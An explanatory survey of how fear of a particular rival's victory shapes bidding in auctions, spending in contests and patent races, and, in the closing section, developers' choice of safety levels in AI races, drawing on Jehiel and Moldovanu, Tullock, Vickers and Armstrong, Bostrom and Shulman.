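A withdrawal works only if the other bidders believe it is final. Some sales make this easy. If bidders have to buy the tender documents and deposit a bond by a fixed deadline, everyone can know that a company that missed the deadline is out. In competitions such as the one to host the Olympic Games, a city can stay out of the final round by not lobbying to be a finalist. An American sports team could keep itself out of the bidding for a player by signing another in the same position, or by spending so much that the league's budget limit prevents it from bidding. Jehiel and Moldovanu admit that none of these methods is perfect, and they don't know of any team that has used one for this purpose. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a team signed a player to keep itself out of an auction or because it needed him.

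Withdrawal also requires a third party that the departing bidder can tolerate and that is strong enough to beat the feared rival. In the earlier example, bidder 1 should have stayed out, but a fairly small change in how the other two bidders feel about each other reverses this. If the harm bidder 2 would suffer from bidder 3's victory falls from 4 to 2, bidder 1 still wins at about 9 when all three take part. But if bidder 1 withdraws, bidder 2 will pay only 3 to stop bidder 3, while bidder 3 will pay 4 to stop bidder 2. Bidder 3 then wins and bidder 1 ends up at −10, so bidder 1 would have done better to stay and pay.

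The third party also has to bid for staying out to help. In the example of the expected loser, if bidders 2 and 3 both stay out, bidder 1 gets the object for almost nothing and bidder 3 still loses 8. Jehiel and Moldovanu find two equilibria here. In one, bidders 1 and 2 enter and bidder 2 wins, and in the other, bidders 1 and 3 enter and bidder 1 wins. They know of no general argument for expecting one over the other.

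In a race between two AI developers, a leader that drops out gives the race to the rival it fears. With several developers, a leader needs to know who would win in its absence, which depends on how the others compare and how much they fear each other. It also needs to know how much of its rival's effort is a response to its own. If the leader only slows down and keeps its computer chips and researchers, it can speed up again, so its rivals have little reason to act as if it had left.

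### Du Pont, Olin and Dow

A company can also bring in a tolerable competitor itself. *Choosing the Competition and Patent Licensing* (Rockett, 1990) models a patent holder that will face either a weak competitor or a strong one after its patent expires. By licensing the weak one, the patent holder can fill the industry with mild competition and stay dominant for longer.

Jehiel and Moldovanu take an example from Rockett's article. Du Pont dominated the American cellophane market. After the US government sued it in 1947 for monopolising the business, Du Pont cancelled a large expansion and licensed Olin Industries to make cellophane. One main reason was to be able to argue in court that there were now three producers. Jehiel and Moldovanu write that the other seems to have been to deter Dow Chemical from entering the market, because Olin was relatively small and less dangerous than Dow.

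According to the findings of fact in the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware's *United States v. EI Du Pont De Nemours & Co* (1953), Du Pont was planning a $12.8 million cellophane plant when the government served its complaint in December 1947. In March 1948 its executive committee refused to pay for the next stage of the design, because the government was asking the court to take plants away from Du Pont, which made a new one look like a bad risk. The committee told its staff to find other companies willing to make cellophane under licence. The staff approached nine, including Goodyear, Allied Chemical and an associate of Eastman Kodak, so they do not seem to have been looking for a weak competitor.

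Olin, which was not one of the nine, approached Du Pont uninvited in October 1948, after studying the business for years, and signed a licence in November 1949. Du Pont received $1 million for patents, know-how and engineering work. Olin had assets of about $180 million. The court put the assets of the owner of Sylvania, the only other American producer, at $165 million or more. Olin and Du Pont were also unfriendly competitors in guns, ammunition and explosives. Olin's first plant had almost half the capacity of Sylvania's, and Olin was soon taking customers from both Sylvania and Du Pont.

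The licence was not exclusive, so Du Pont could have licensed Dow too. Dow was not among the nine companies Du Pont approached, or among the ten that the government originally accused Du Pont of excluding. Fear of Dow could explain why Du Pont didn't approach it, but so could a lack of interest on either side.

The evidence for the legal motive is much stronger. Time's *Wrapped in Cellophane*, published while Du Pont was still looking for a licensee, reported that the company wanted more competition as evidence that it had no monopoly. At first Du Pont could find nobody willing to invest the roughly $20 million a plant would cost. The court's findings are not conclusive about Dow, since Du Pont was the defendant and would hardly have volunteered that it was choosing its competitors. But they make the case a poor example of keeping out a feared rival, and they show how easily a decision can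 be attributed to fear when it had another cause.

### Letting someone else pay

In the nuclear weapons example, A and B each hoped that the other would pay to keep the weapon from C. Jehiel and Moldovanu show how ordinary market competition can create the same problem.

Suppose three companies make the same product, and its price is 80 minus the total number of units they sell. Companies 1 and 2 can make a unit for 20, while company 3 needs 36. If each chooses the output that maximizes its own profit, given what the others produce, companies 1 and 2 earn 361 each and company 3 earns 9. An inventor now auctions a patent that would cut company 3's unit cost to 32 and is of no use to the others. With the patent, company 3 would earn 36, and the others would earn 324 each. The patent is therefore worth 27 to company 3, and company 3's use of it would cost each of the others 37.

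Either of the efficient companies would pay slightly more than 27 to buy the patent and not use it. But whichever one expects to do so would be better off not taking part in the auction, so the three companies cannot all be sure to take part. Jehiel and Moldovanu's 2005 survey likens this to a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give way. In one equilibrium of the bidding, both companies decide at random whether to bid enough to keep out the company they fear, and sometimes neither does, so that company wins. Selling two objects instead of one can help the established companies, because they can share the cost of keeping a newcomer out by buying one each.

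When one of them does buy the patent, consumers pay 39 for the product instead of the 38 they would have paid if the invention had been used. Jehiel and Moldovanu suggest that such purchases may explain "sleeping patents", which companies own but never use.

The outcome would be different for a bigger invention. If it cut company 3's cost to 24, it would be worth 135 to company 3 and would cost each of the other two companies 105. Neither would outbid company 3 on its own, although together they would lose 210.

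### Why agreements come apart

A contract between the bidders may not solve these problems. In the example of the two enemies, any sale does more harm than the object is worth, so the group does best if the seller keeps it. But Jehiel and Moldovanu show that no agreement for the seller to keep it is stable, even if everyone can talk freely and pay each other.

As in the nuclear weapons model, a pact without payments fails. It fails here because the seller and bidder 3 can both gain by trading the object for 0.50. To prevent this, bidders 1 and 2 could each pay the seller 1 to keep it. But the three bidders could do better without the seller by promising each other not to buy, with bidders 1 and 2 each paying bidder 3 only 0.75. Bidder 1 can then do better still by leaving that pact and paying the seller 0.50 to keep the object. But a seller who gets only 0.50 would rather sell to bidder 3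 for 0.75.

In economic theory, an agreement belongs to the "core" if no group of participants can break away and make all its members better off. Whether a group gains by leaving depends on how everyone else reacts. Jehiel and Moldovanu assume that a group leaves only if it would gain even when the others respond in the way that hurts it most. Although this assumption is the most favorable to agreements, they still fail the test unless one buyer values the object very highly.

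The bribes that the losers could offer determine how highly a buyer must value the object for a sale to go through. Suppose a buyer's victory would harm the others by H in total. They would pay the seller up to H to cancel the sale, so the price must be at least H. They would also pay the buyer up to H to walk away, so the buyer's profit must be at least H. The buyer must therefore value the object at 2H or more. In the example, even the least harmful winner, bidder 3, does harm of 6, so it would have to value the object at 12 or more, but its value is only 1.

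The result depends on groups being able to make side deals. The 2005 survey describes an auction by Ranger whose outcome lies in a kind of core, but only because the rules do not allow bidders to compensate each other. It also reports a related model in which companies can keep reselling an object until a deadline, when its owner must use it. In one example, company 1 would gain 6.5 from using the object and harm nobody. Company 2 would gain 10.1 but do 4 in harm to the others, so the total gain would be only 6.1. Company 2 ends up with the object whoever owns it at the start. Company 1 is willing to sell because it bears only 1 of the 4 in harm, and the companies that bear the rest cannot block the sale. If every company could veto every sale, the object would go to company 1.

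Jehiel and Moldovanu illustrate these difficulties with a South Korean contract for high-speed trains in the early 1990s. Only three bidders had the technology: a Japanese group led by Mitsubishi, Germany's Siemens, and the French-British company GEC-Alsthom. South Korea wanted the winner to pass on as much of its technology as possible, so the winner would be helping to create a fourth, cheaper competitor. The European companies had more advanced technology to pass on, but they also feared that winning the contract would help the Japanese group develop something better. The French and German governments tried to persuade Siemens and GEC-Alsthom to bid together and share the profits, but both companies refused. The case does not quite fit the theory, because the two companies never made an agreement that could break down, and they may have had commercial reasons for thinking they would do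 better alone.

### Open and sealed bids

The form of the auction also matters, because it determines what bidders can learn about who is likely to win. The bidder from the first section, for example, has a stake of 40 against A and 15 against B. In a sealed-bid auction it must choose one bid in advance, such as 27.5 if it thinks A and B are equally likely to win. It may then lose to A at a price it would have been willing to beat, or pay 25 to stop B when doing so was worth only 15 to it.

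In an open auction, everyone can see the price rise and bidders drop out, so the bidder can stay in for as long as A does, up to 40, and leave if A leaves and the price has already passed 15. Das Varma (2002), in *Standard Auctions with Identity-Dependent Externalities*, shows that it is therefore worth staying in until the price is fairly high, to see who else remains. Several bidders may also quit one after another at the same price, as you would expect if some had stayed only to stop a rival that has just left. Bidders regret their choices less often than after a sealed-bid auction, but if the harms are large and one-sided, they also pay the seller more on average.

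Das Varma finds that when the harms are reciprocal, the bidder with the highest stand-alone value wins the open auction. If the last two bidders would each lose 10 from the other's victory, each is willing to pay 10 more, so the one with the higher stand-alone value still wins.

A seller can also choose whether to tell bidders who else is taking part. Das Varma (2002), in *Who else is bidding?*, finds that for many kinds of auction it is better to reveal the names, because bidders can then judge more accurately what winning is worth to them. But this result assumes that the same bidders take part either way. Jehiel and Moldovanu note that a seller can prevent strategic withdrawals by keeping the list secret, because a bidder's withdrawal cannot reassure others who don't know about it.

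## Contests and patent races, where losers also pay

In contests such as patent races, lobbying and wars, losers do not get their money back, so anyone thinking of entering has to decide whether it is worth trying. A rival plainly determined to win may persuade them to give up. Fear can therefore discourage competition as well as increase it.

### Fear on one side and on both

In the standard model, which the economist Gordon Tullock published in 1980, a participant's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. It works like a raffle with no refunds, where someone who buys 30 of 100 tickets sold has a 30% chance of winning.

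Suppose two participants, i and j, spend x_i and x_j. Participant i wins with probability p = x_i / (x_i + x_j). It gains v_i if it wins and loses h_ji if j wins, so on average it ends up with

p·v_i − (1 − p)·h_ji − x_i = p·S_i − h_ji − x_i,

where S_i = v_i + h_ji is its stake. It therefore behaves like someone who has already lost h_ji and is competing for a prize worth S_i.

Each extra unit that i spends raises its chance of winning by about x_j / (x_i + x_j)². It should go on spending until that increase is worth only what it costs, which happens when S_i·x_j = (x_i + x_j)². For j, the condition is S_j·x_i = (x_i + x_j)². Both can hold only if x_i / x_j = S_i / S_j, so the participants spend in proportion to their stakes. Putting this back into either condition gives

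x_i = S_i²·S_j / (S_i + S_j)².

Here are the results for two participants, A and B, who each value winning at 100. A participant who fears the other loses 100 if the other wins.

| | A spends | B spends | A's chance | A ends up with | B ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither fears the other | 25 | 25 | 50% | 25 | 25 |
| Only A fears B | 44.4 | 22.2 | 67% | −11.1 | 11.1 |
| Each fears the other | 50 | 50 | 50% | −50 | −50 |

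When both rivals are afraid, each spends 50, twice as much as it would without fear, and their chances of winning stay the same. Each is worse off by 75. This consists of 50 in expected harm, from an even chance of suffering a harm of 100, and 25 in extra spending. Both would gain by agreeing to spend 25 each, but either could then do better by breaking the agreement.

When only A is afraid, B spends slightly less than it would if neither were. B's best reply to A's spending is √(100·x_A) − x_A, which rises until A spends 25 and then falls, because A has bought so many of the tickets that B gets too little for its money. If A were much more afraid and stood to lose 900 from B's victory, A would spend 82.6 and B only 8.3. However frightened A was, it would never spend more than 100, because B's stake limits how much B will spend.

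So the costly race comes from fear on both sides. If B starts to fear A as well, B's spending rises from 22.2 to 50 and A's payoff falls from −11.1 to −50. In this example, a leading AI developer that fears a laggard has good reason to convince the laggard that it has nothing to fear. But B cuts its spending from 25 to 22.2 only if it knows that fear has made A more determined to win.

### Friends and enemies

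*A Generalized Model of Rent-Seeking Behavior* (Linster, 1993) extends Tullock's model to participants who care which of their rivals wins. "Rent-seeking" means spending money to obtain a privilege, such as a monopoly licence. Linster gives each participant a list of values, one for each possible winner, so losing to one rival can be worse than losing to another.

The spending rule for two participants extends naturally to more. For each participant who competes, the stake against each rival times that rival's spending, summed over all rivals, must equal the square of total spending. A stake against a rival that spends a lot therefore counts for more than an equal stake against one that spends little.

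*Extremism Drives Out Moderation* (Klose and Kovenock, 2012) discusses two of Linster's examples, each with three participants. We can picture one as an election between Left, Centre and Right, in which each gets 100 from winning. Left and Right get 50 if Centre wins, but only 25 if the opposite extreme wins. Centre gets 50 if either of them wins. Left and Right therefore have a stake of 75 against each other, and all the other stakes are 50.

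In Tullock's model, Left and Right spend 16 each and Centre spends 8. Centre wins only 20% of the time, although its victory would be best for the three as a group, with a total value of 200 instead of 175.

The other example has two allies and a common enemy. Each participant gets 100 from winning, and an ally gets 50 if its friend wins, but nobody gets anything from an enemy's victory. The allies spend 16.3 each and the enemy spends 24.5, so the enemy wins 43% of the time. If the allies did not care about each other, all three would spend 22.2 and the enemy would win a third of the time. Each ally spends less when it cares about the other because it relies partly on its friend to win, and this makes the enemy more likely to win.

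A participant with many enemies spends the most. *Network-Dependent Externalities in Contests* (Boosey and Brown, 2022) gives formulas for a contest in which a central participant and each of its rivals fear each other, but the rivals don't fear one another. Suppose there are five rivals, the prize is worth 100 to everyone, and a victory does 50 of harm to each participant who fears the winner. Without the harm, each of the six would spend 13.9. With it, the central participant spends 32.5, while each rival still spends about 14. The central participant's chance of winning rises from 17% to 32%, but its expected payoff is about −35, compared with −16 for each rival.

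### When the highest effort always wins

In Tullock's model, someone who spends less than a rival may still win by chance. In an all-pay auction, everyone pays and the highest spender always wins. Klose and Kovenock treat the all-pay auction as an approximation to contests in which chance matters little.

With two participants, neither can settle on a fixed amount. If B always spent 60, A would spend slightly more, and B would then do better to spend nothing. Suppose winning is worth 100 to each and neither is harmed by the other's victory. Each then picks an amount between 0 and 100 at random and spends 50 on average, which cancels out their expected winnings. If each would also lose 100 from the other's victory, they spend 100 each on average and end up at −100 on average, which is no better than certain defeat.

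Fear on one side has a stronger effect here than in Tullock's model. If only A is afraid, with a stake of 200 against B's 100, A still spends 50 on average, the same as without fear. But A's willingness to spend more discourages B, which now stays out half the time. B's average spending falls from 50 to 25, and A wins 75% of the time.

#### Why moderates give up

With three participants, this discouragement can fall on a bystander. Klose and Kovenock assume that any two participants have equal stakes against each other. They call a participant "radical" if it belongs to every pair with the largest stake, and "centrist" otherwise. In the election example, Left and Right are the radicals. If the contest is an all-pay auction, Centre spends nothing at all:

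| | Tullock contest | All-pay auction |
|---|---|---|
| Left and Right each spend | 16 | 37.5 on average |
| Centre spends | 8 | 0 |
| Centre's chance of winning | 20% | 0% |
| Left and Right each end up with | 44 | 25 |
| Centre ends up with | 52 | 50 |

Left and Right each spend a random amount between 0 and 75. Winning is worth 50 more to Centre than losing. If Centre spent 37.5, it would have an even chance of beating either one, but only a one-in-four chance of beating both. That chance is worth 12.5 to Centre, a third of what it costs. Centre would have to spend 75 to be certain of winning, which is more than winning is worth to it.

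Klose and Kovenock prove that this is the only equilibrium with two radicals and one centrist with equal stakes against both. With more centrists, there is still an equilibrium in which none of them spends anything, even if they vastly outnumber the radicals. A centrist can win an auction where only the winner pays, as the third bidder did between two enemies in the last section, because a losing bid costs it nothing.

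In the example of the two allies, one ally can leave the fighting to the other. The remaining ally and the enemy then each spend 50 on average, win half the time, and end up with nothing on average. The ally that stayed out gets 50 whenever its friend wins, or 25 on average, so it does much better than its friend even though they have the same preferences. The fighting ally cannot gain by leaving too, because the enemy would then win for almost nothing.

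The model doesn't determine which ally gets to stay out. In another equilibrium, all three compete and each ends up with about 16. The enemy still spends more on average than either ally.

#### How many take part

The same reasoning shows when only two participants will compete in an all-pay auction. If two participants have equal stakes against each other, a third can stay out when its average stake against them is no higher than their stake against each other. *The all-pay auction with complete information and identity-dependent externalities* (Klose and Kovenock, 2015) gives a necessary and sufficient condition that also covers unequal stakes. In an ordinary all-pay auction, usually only the two participants who value the prize most take part, and small externalities don't change this.

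In a Tullock contest, a third participant can stay out of a fight between two others only if its average stake against them is no more than half of their stake against each other. Even low spending has some chance of winning, so it takes a much fiercer fight to keep a bystander out. This happens in one of Boosey and Brown's examples, where each of six participants has one bitter rival and four friends. Winning the prize is worth 100, a rival's victory brings a loss of 90, and a friend's victory brings a gain of 30 or 15, depending on the friend. If two rivals fight each other, each has a stake of 190 and spends 47.5. Each of the other four has an average stake of 77.5 against those two, which is less than half of 190, so it spends nothing.

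There are three pairs of rivals, and any one pair could compete while the others stay out. There is also an equilibrium in which all six take part and spend only 13.9 each. As in the auctions of the last section, which of these happens depends on what people expect.

Owning part of a rival lowers a company's stake in beating it, which is the opposite of the effect of fear. A company that would gain 100 from winning, but would get 45 from its shares if a rival won, has a stake of 55 against that rival. Konrad (2006) finds that the strongest company in an all-pay auction may not compete at all if it owns a large share of the second strongest. Both companies may earn more as a result, but the prize may go to a company that can make less use of it.

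### The monopolist and the newcomer

In 1982, the economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery applied the idea of pre-emption to patents. They asked whether a monopolist would outspend a newcomer for an invention that would let the newcomer into the monopolist's market. *Patent Races and Market Structure* (Vickers, 1985) covers their argument and the dispute that followed in detail.

Suppose a monopoly is worth 100, but two competing companies would earn only 40 each. The new technology is no better than the monopolist's own, so its only use is to let a newcomer enter the market. The newcomer would pay up to 40 for the patent. The monopolist would pay up to 60, because its profit would fall from 100 to 40 if the newcomer won. The monopolist can therefore win by paying 40 and keep its monopoly.

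The monopolist's stand-alone value for the patent is zero, so its whole stake of 60 is harm it wants to avoid. It outbids the newcomer because 100 − 40 > 40. In general, it does so whenever a monopoly earns more than two competitors earn together, which is usually true because competitors push down each other's prices. Customers lose out, as they do with sleeping patents.

Gilbert and Newbery used an auction in which only the winner pays. The result is less certain if the loser pays too:

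| | Monopolist spends | Newcomer spends | Monopolist's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the winner pays | 40 | 0 | 100% |
| All-pay auction | 20 on average | 13.3 on average | 67% |
| Tullock contest | 14.4 | 9.6 | 60% |

The monopolist has the advantage each time because its stake is larger, but it can be sure of winning only in the ordinary auction.

The order of moves can also make the outcome certain again. If the monopolist commits to spending 40 before the newcomer decides, the newcomer gives up. Vickers points out that moving first is a disadvantage for the monopolist. If the newcomer had to move first, it would expect to be outspent and wouldn't try, so the monopolist could get the patent for almost nothing.

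#### Several ways in

Pre-emption gets more expensive if any one of several inventions would let the newcomer in, because the monopolist then has to win the patent on every one. With two patents, keeping the newcomer out would cost the monopolist 80 and save it only 60, so it should let the newcomer in.

Fiercer competition makes pre-emption more attractive. If two competitors would earn only 10 each, the newcomer's entry would cost the monopolist 90, while the newcomer would pay only 10 per patent. The monopolist could afford to block up to eight patents.

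When several companies are already in the market, each would prefer another to pay for keeping the newcomer out, as in the patent example in the last section. Vickers finds that they can solve this problem by bidding as a joint venture, which they have a reason to form as long as the patent would not cut costs by a major amount.

#### Selling the prize afterwards

Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objects that the newcomer could sell the patent to the monopolist. Both would gain, because the monopoly is worth 100 and the two competitors would earn only 80 between them. If they would agree on a price of 50, winning the race is worth 50 to the newcomer and saves the monopolist 50. Their stakes are equal, so the company that can do the research more cheaply wins.

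Gilbert and Newbery replied that if companies can bargain over patents, they can also bargain over research. The monopolist could hire the newcomer's better scientists or buy its equipment, and win the race itself. Vickers sides with them in most cases, mainly because competition authorities would be unlikely to allow a patent sale that preserved a monopoly. The monopolist may also be better at the research because of its experience.

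Salant's point still matters for any race driven by fear, because a participant that could buy the prize back after losing has less to fear. In the example, the possibility of a sale cuts the monopolist's stake from 60 to 50. A participant that expects to have no chance to buy, or no rival willing to sell, has to count the full harm of losing.

### When success takes time

In *Uncertain innovation and the persistence of monopoly*, Reinganum (1983) reached the opposite conclusion to Gilbert and Newbery. In her model, more research makes a discovery more likely at any moment, but nobody knows when it will come. If the invention is sufficiently revolutionary, the monopolist does less research than the newcomer and is less likely to win.

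A monopolist and a newcomer are racing for an invention that would give the winner the whole market and leave the loser with nothing. The invention is worth V to either company. Until one of them succeeds, the monopolist earns profits from its old product, and the newcomer earns nothing.

Let W be the payoff a company can expect while the race is still going on, and V its payoff once it makes the discovery. The discovery gains it V − W, which is its incentive to do more research. The monopolist's current profits make its W larger, so it gains less from an early discovery. If the old product earns 10 a year, making the discovery a year sooner costs the monopolist 10 in lost profits, while the newcomer has no such profits to lose.

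With a smaller invention, the loser might still be able to compete, so the monopolist also has a monopoly to protect. Its current profits give it a reason to slow down, but it also wants to hurry because it fears competition. As the invention gets closer to replacing the old product completely, that fear becomes a weaker motive relative to the newcomer's desire to enter. Reinganum's result therefore covers some inventions that would leave the monopolist with a little business.

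Reinganum attributed the difference between her result and Gilbert and Newbery's to uncertainty. Vickers thinks this overstates the role of uncertainty, because the models also differ in the order of moves. In Reinganum's model both companies choose their research effort at the same time, but a monopolist that could commit first might discourage the newcomer even if success were uncertain. Gilbert and Newbery also constructed an example with simultaneous choices and no uncertainty about research in which the newcomer is more likely to win.

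Patent race models also differ in whether anyone can build up a lead. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* notes that in models like Reinganum's, the chance of a discovery today doesn't depend on past research. Nobody can therefore build a lead that discourages others. In models where progress is certain, even a tiny advantage can make a rival give up. Real research is somewhere in between, because knowledge accumulates but the last step can still come as a surprise.

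#### Profit incentive and competitive threat

In *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, Gilbert (2006) defines a company's incentive to innovate as the difference between its profit if it invests in research and its profit if it doesn't. But its profit if it doesn't invest depends on what its rivals do. In *Strategic R&D Policy*, Beath, Katsoulacos and Ulph (1989) separate two forces that decide the outcome of research races and use them to examine government subsidies for research.

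A company's profit incentive is what it would gain from the invention compared with nobody having it, which corresponds to the stand-alone value. The competitive threat is the difference between winning and seeing a rival win, which is the stake. In Gilbert and Newbery's example, the monopolist has a profit incentive of 0 and faces a competitive threat of 60, while both are 40 for the newcomer. In Reinganum's case, if the old monopoly is worth 60 and the invention 100, the monopolist's profit incentive is 40 and the competitive threat is 100. Both are 100 for the newcomer, so the monopolist never has more reason to hurry than the newcomer.

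How much each force matters depends on how soon the rival is likely to succeed. Go back to the monopolist that has no use for the patent but would lose 60 if the newcomer got it. Suppose the newcomer's chance of success is the same every year, and the monopolist discounts future profits at 5% a year. If the newcomer succeeds at an average rate of y times a year, having the patent today is worth 60·y / (y + 0.05) to the monopolist:

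| Average time until the newcomer succeeds | Value of having the patent now |
|---|---|
| 100 years | 10 |
| 20 years | 30 |
| 2 years | 54.5 |

The monopolist has little reason to spend anything while the newcomer is far from success, but it will spend almost its whole stake when the newcomer is close. A leader in an AI race can fear a rival's victory just as much however close the rival is, but it has much more room to ease off if the rival is many years from success. The leader's estimate of the rival's progress may therefore matter as much as its opinion of the rival.

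### A race to stop someone else

In the models so far, each participant either decides once how much to spend or does research at a steady rate. With Christopher Harris, Vickers also studied a race in which two companies take turns to move and can see each other's progress. The challenger wants to win the patent, while the defender has no use for it and only wants to stop the challenger.

The defender has a surprising advantage. A challenger that gains a better position must still pay to finish the race, so a position far from the finish is worth little to it. The defender can stop without finishing once it holds a position from which it could beat any further attempt. It will therefore pay up to its whole stake for such a position, however far away the finish is.

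As a result, the defender can hold off a challenger that is closer to the finish, better at research and more eager to win. If the defender starts in a strong enough position, neither company does anything, because the challenger knows that the defender would respond to any serious attempt, and the defender has nothing to respond to. But if the challenger starts close enough to the finish, the defender gives up immediately and the challenger can proceed at its own pace.

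This is the most encouraging result for a leader that wants to ease off, because it shows that even a leader that fears its rival's victory can sometimes just be ready to race, without racing constantly. But the leader has to notice the rival's move and respond before the rival wins, and the rival has to believe that the leader will do so. Vickers considers the lack of uncertainty the least satisfactory part of the model. If the leader cannot see how far its rival has got, or the rival could win with one sudden advance, waiting becomes much more dangerous.

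Vickers also looked at races with several stages, in which a company can influence how quickly it finishes each stage but can't be sure when it will. Each company wants the prize and minds the other's victory only because it means losing that prize. They compete hardest when they are level. In the version where a company wins by getting a certain number of stages ahead, both cut their efforts sharply once one takes the lead, and the leader usually wins. A company comfortably ahead can slow down because its rival does too. If the gap closes, both speed up again.

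## How fear of a rival changes an AI developer's choice of safety

The contest models in the last section leave out safety, which an AI developer can give up to gain speed. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built the first formal model of this choice in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Their model includes a measure of how much each developer minds a rival's success. The paper began as a technical report of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute and appeared in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016.

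### Capability minus safety

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team also chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. Precautions slow a team down, so a less capable team can overtake a more capable one by taking fewer of them.

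The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team's payoff is:

- 1 if its own AI succeeds
- 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds
- 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it

All teams have the same enmity, e, towards each other. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds. If e is 0.4, a rival's success is 40% as bad as a disaster, and if e is 1, it is just as bad.

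Enmity in this sense covers ambition as well as fear. A company that would hate to miss the profits and a government that expects a rival to dominate it could both have an enmity of 0.8, and they would behave the same way in the model.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, because developers knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. All the teams then face the same choice, so they pick the same safety level, and each of the n teams has a 1/n chance of winning.

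Now let one team lower its safety by a small amount, ε. This has two effects:

- **Gain.** The team's chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se. The gain is therefore ε·se/μ.
- **Cost.** The team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster. This costs it ε/n.

The teams have no reason to change their safety when the gain equals the cost, which gives

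s = μ/(en).

If this comes to more than 1, they take every precaution.

With two teams and μ = 1, the risk of disaster is 50% at an enmity of 1, 37.5% at 0.8 and zero at 0.5. So in this example, the teams can be safe despite some enmity, as long as each thinks the other's success would be no more than half as bad as a disaster.

A higher μ means that ability matters more and cutting corners matters less. If μ were 2, two teams would be completely safe even at an enmity of 1. More teams make the race more dangerous. With five teams, μ = 1 and an enmity of 1, the risk rises to 80%. Cutting safety improves a team's chance of winning by the same amount as before, but a team that expects to win only one time in five has less to lose by making its own AI dangerous.

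Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) show in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that dividing the same resources among more companies shifts those resources towards speed, according to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. They also find that when the market is above a critical size, companies race even though they should expect to lose, on balance, from achieving AGI.

### When teams know who is ahead

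If every team's capability is public, the leader's safety depends on its lead, Δ, the difference between its capability and the next team's. How safe the leader can be depends on when the next team would be tempted to overtake it.

Suppose the leader chooses safety level s. To overtake it, the laggard must choose a safety level just below s − Δ, so winning would be worth about s − Δ to it. Staying behind is worth s(1 − e). The laggard therefore stays behind as long as s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses Δ/e, or complete safety if its lead Δ is at least e.

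With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.25. The laggard could win by cutting its own safety to 0.05, but it would gain nothing over staying behind. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the laggard could win with a safety level of 0.3, for a payoff of 0.3 rather than the 0.1 it would get by staying behind. If enmity were 0.4, the leader could choose 0.5 without giving the laggard a reason to overtake it.

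Only the laggard's enmity enters this calculation. Armstrong and colleagues mention unequal enmities as a refinement they left out, but the same reasoning applies. However little the leader minds losing, it would rather win than let a less careful laggard win, so it gives up as much safety as the laggard's enmity requires. The leader therefore benefits if the laggard does not fear it, as in a Tullock contest.

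Knowing more makes the race more dangerous. For two teams and μ = 1, the paper's formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Enmity | No capabilities known | Each team knows only its own | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.8 | 37.5% | 63% | 59% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When the teams know each other's capabilities, the danger comes from close races, in which the leader has to give up a lot of safety to stay ahead. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the most risk, and the danger is greatest when all the teams are weak.

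These results depend on the team with the highest score always winning. A team that is barely behind can then go from certain defeat to certain victory by cutting safety slightly. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* (2018), a post on the forum LessWrong written partly with Nuño Sempere, identifies this jump as the reason simple models of this kind produce a race to the bottom.

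*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) removes the jump by having a higher score raise the chance of victory without guaranteeing it. If luck matters enough, making capabilities public is often safer than letting each team know only its own, because teams that discover they are far apart compete less. In the paper's model, a loser's AI can also cause a disaster. This makes the race more dangerous, partly because losers tend to have taken fewer precautions, and partly because each team relies on the others' precautions. Higher enmity still increases the risk, especially if small advantages decide the race or the losers' AI is a large part of the danger.

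### When a leader should ease off

Armstrong and colleagues work out what happens when every team has adjusted to the others. A leader deciding whether to ease off only has to judge whether a little more safety is worth a slightly lower chance of beating a particular rival. Armstrong and colleagues don't give a rule for this, but one follows from the payoffs in their model.

Suppose there are two developers. The leader wins with probability p and has a safety level of s_L, while its rival has a safety level of s_F. On average, the leader gets

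p·s_L + (1 − p)·s_F(1 − e).

Suppose also that each unit of extra safety lowers the leader's chance of winning by k. If k is 1, one more percentage point of safety costs it one percentage point of p. Extra safety is useful to the leader only if it wins, so a small increase δ gains it pδ. It also moves a chance of kδ from winning, which is worth s_L, to losing, which is worth s_F(1 − e). Easing off therefore pays when

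p > k[s_L − s_F(1 − e)].

The expression in brackets is the leader's stake, meaning how much better winning is for the leader than losing. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* derives an equivalent rule and shows that Armstrong and colleagues' model is a special case. If all the teams have the same safety level, p = 1/n and k = 1/μ, the rule gives s = μ/(en) again.

Here are some invented examples in which p is 0.6 and k is 1, so the leader should ease off if its stake is below 0.6:

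| Rival | Leader's safety | Rival's safety | Enmity | Leader's stake | Ease off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and friendly | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Reckless but friendly | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.70 | No |
| Careful but hostile | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 | No |
| Reckless but friendly | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Careful but hostile | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.42 | Yes |

In the last two rows, the leader should now ease off even though the rivals are no less dangerous than before. Its own AI is as likely as not to cause a disaster, so winning is worth less to it. A rival's recklessness gives a leader good reason to race only if the leader is already fairly careful.

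Even where the answer is "no", there is a limit to how much safety the leader should give up. Suppose p kept rising by one percentage point for each point of safety the leader gave up. Against the reckless rival, it would do best to cut its safety from 0.8 to 0.75, and against the hostile one to 0.74. Even if the rival's AI were certain to cause a disaster, the leader should go no lower than 0.7, because its chance of winning without a disaster is highest there, at 49%.

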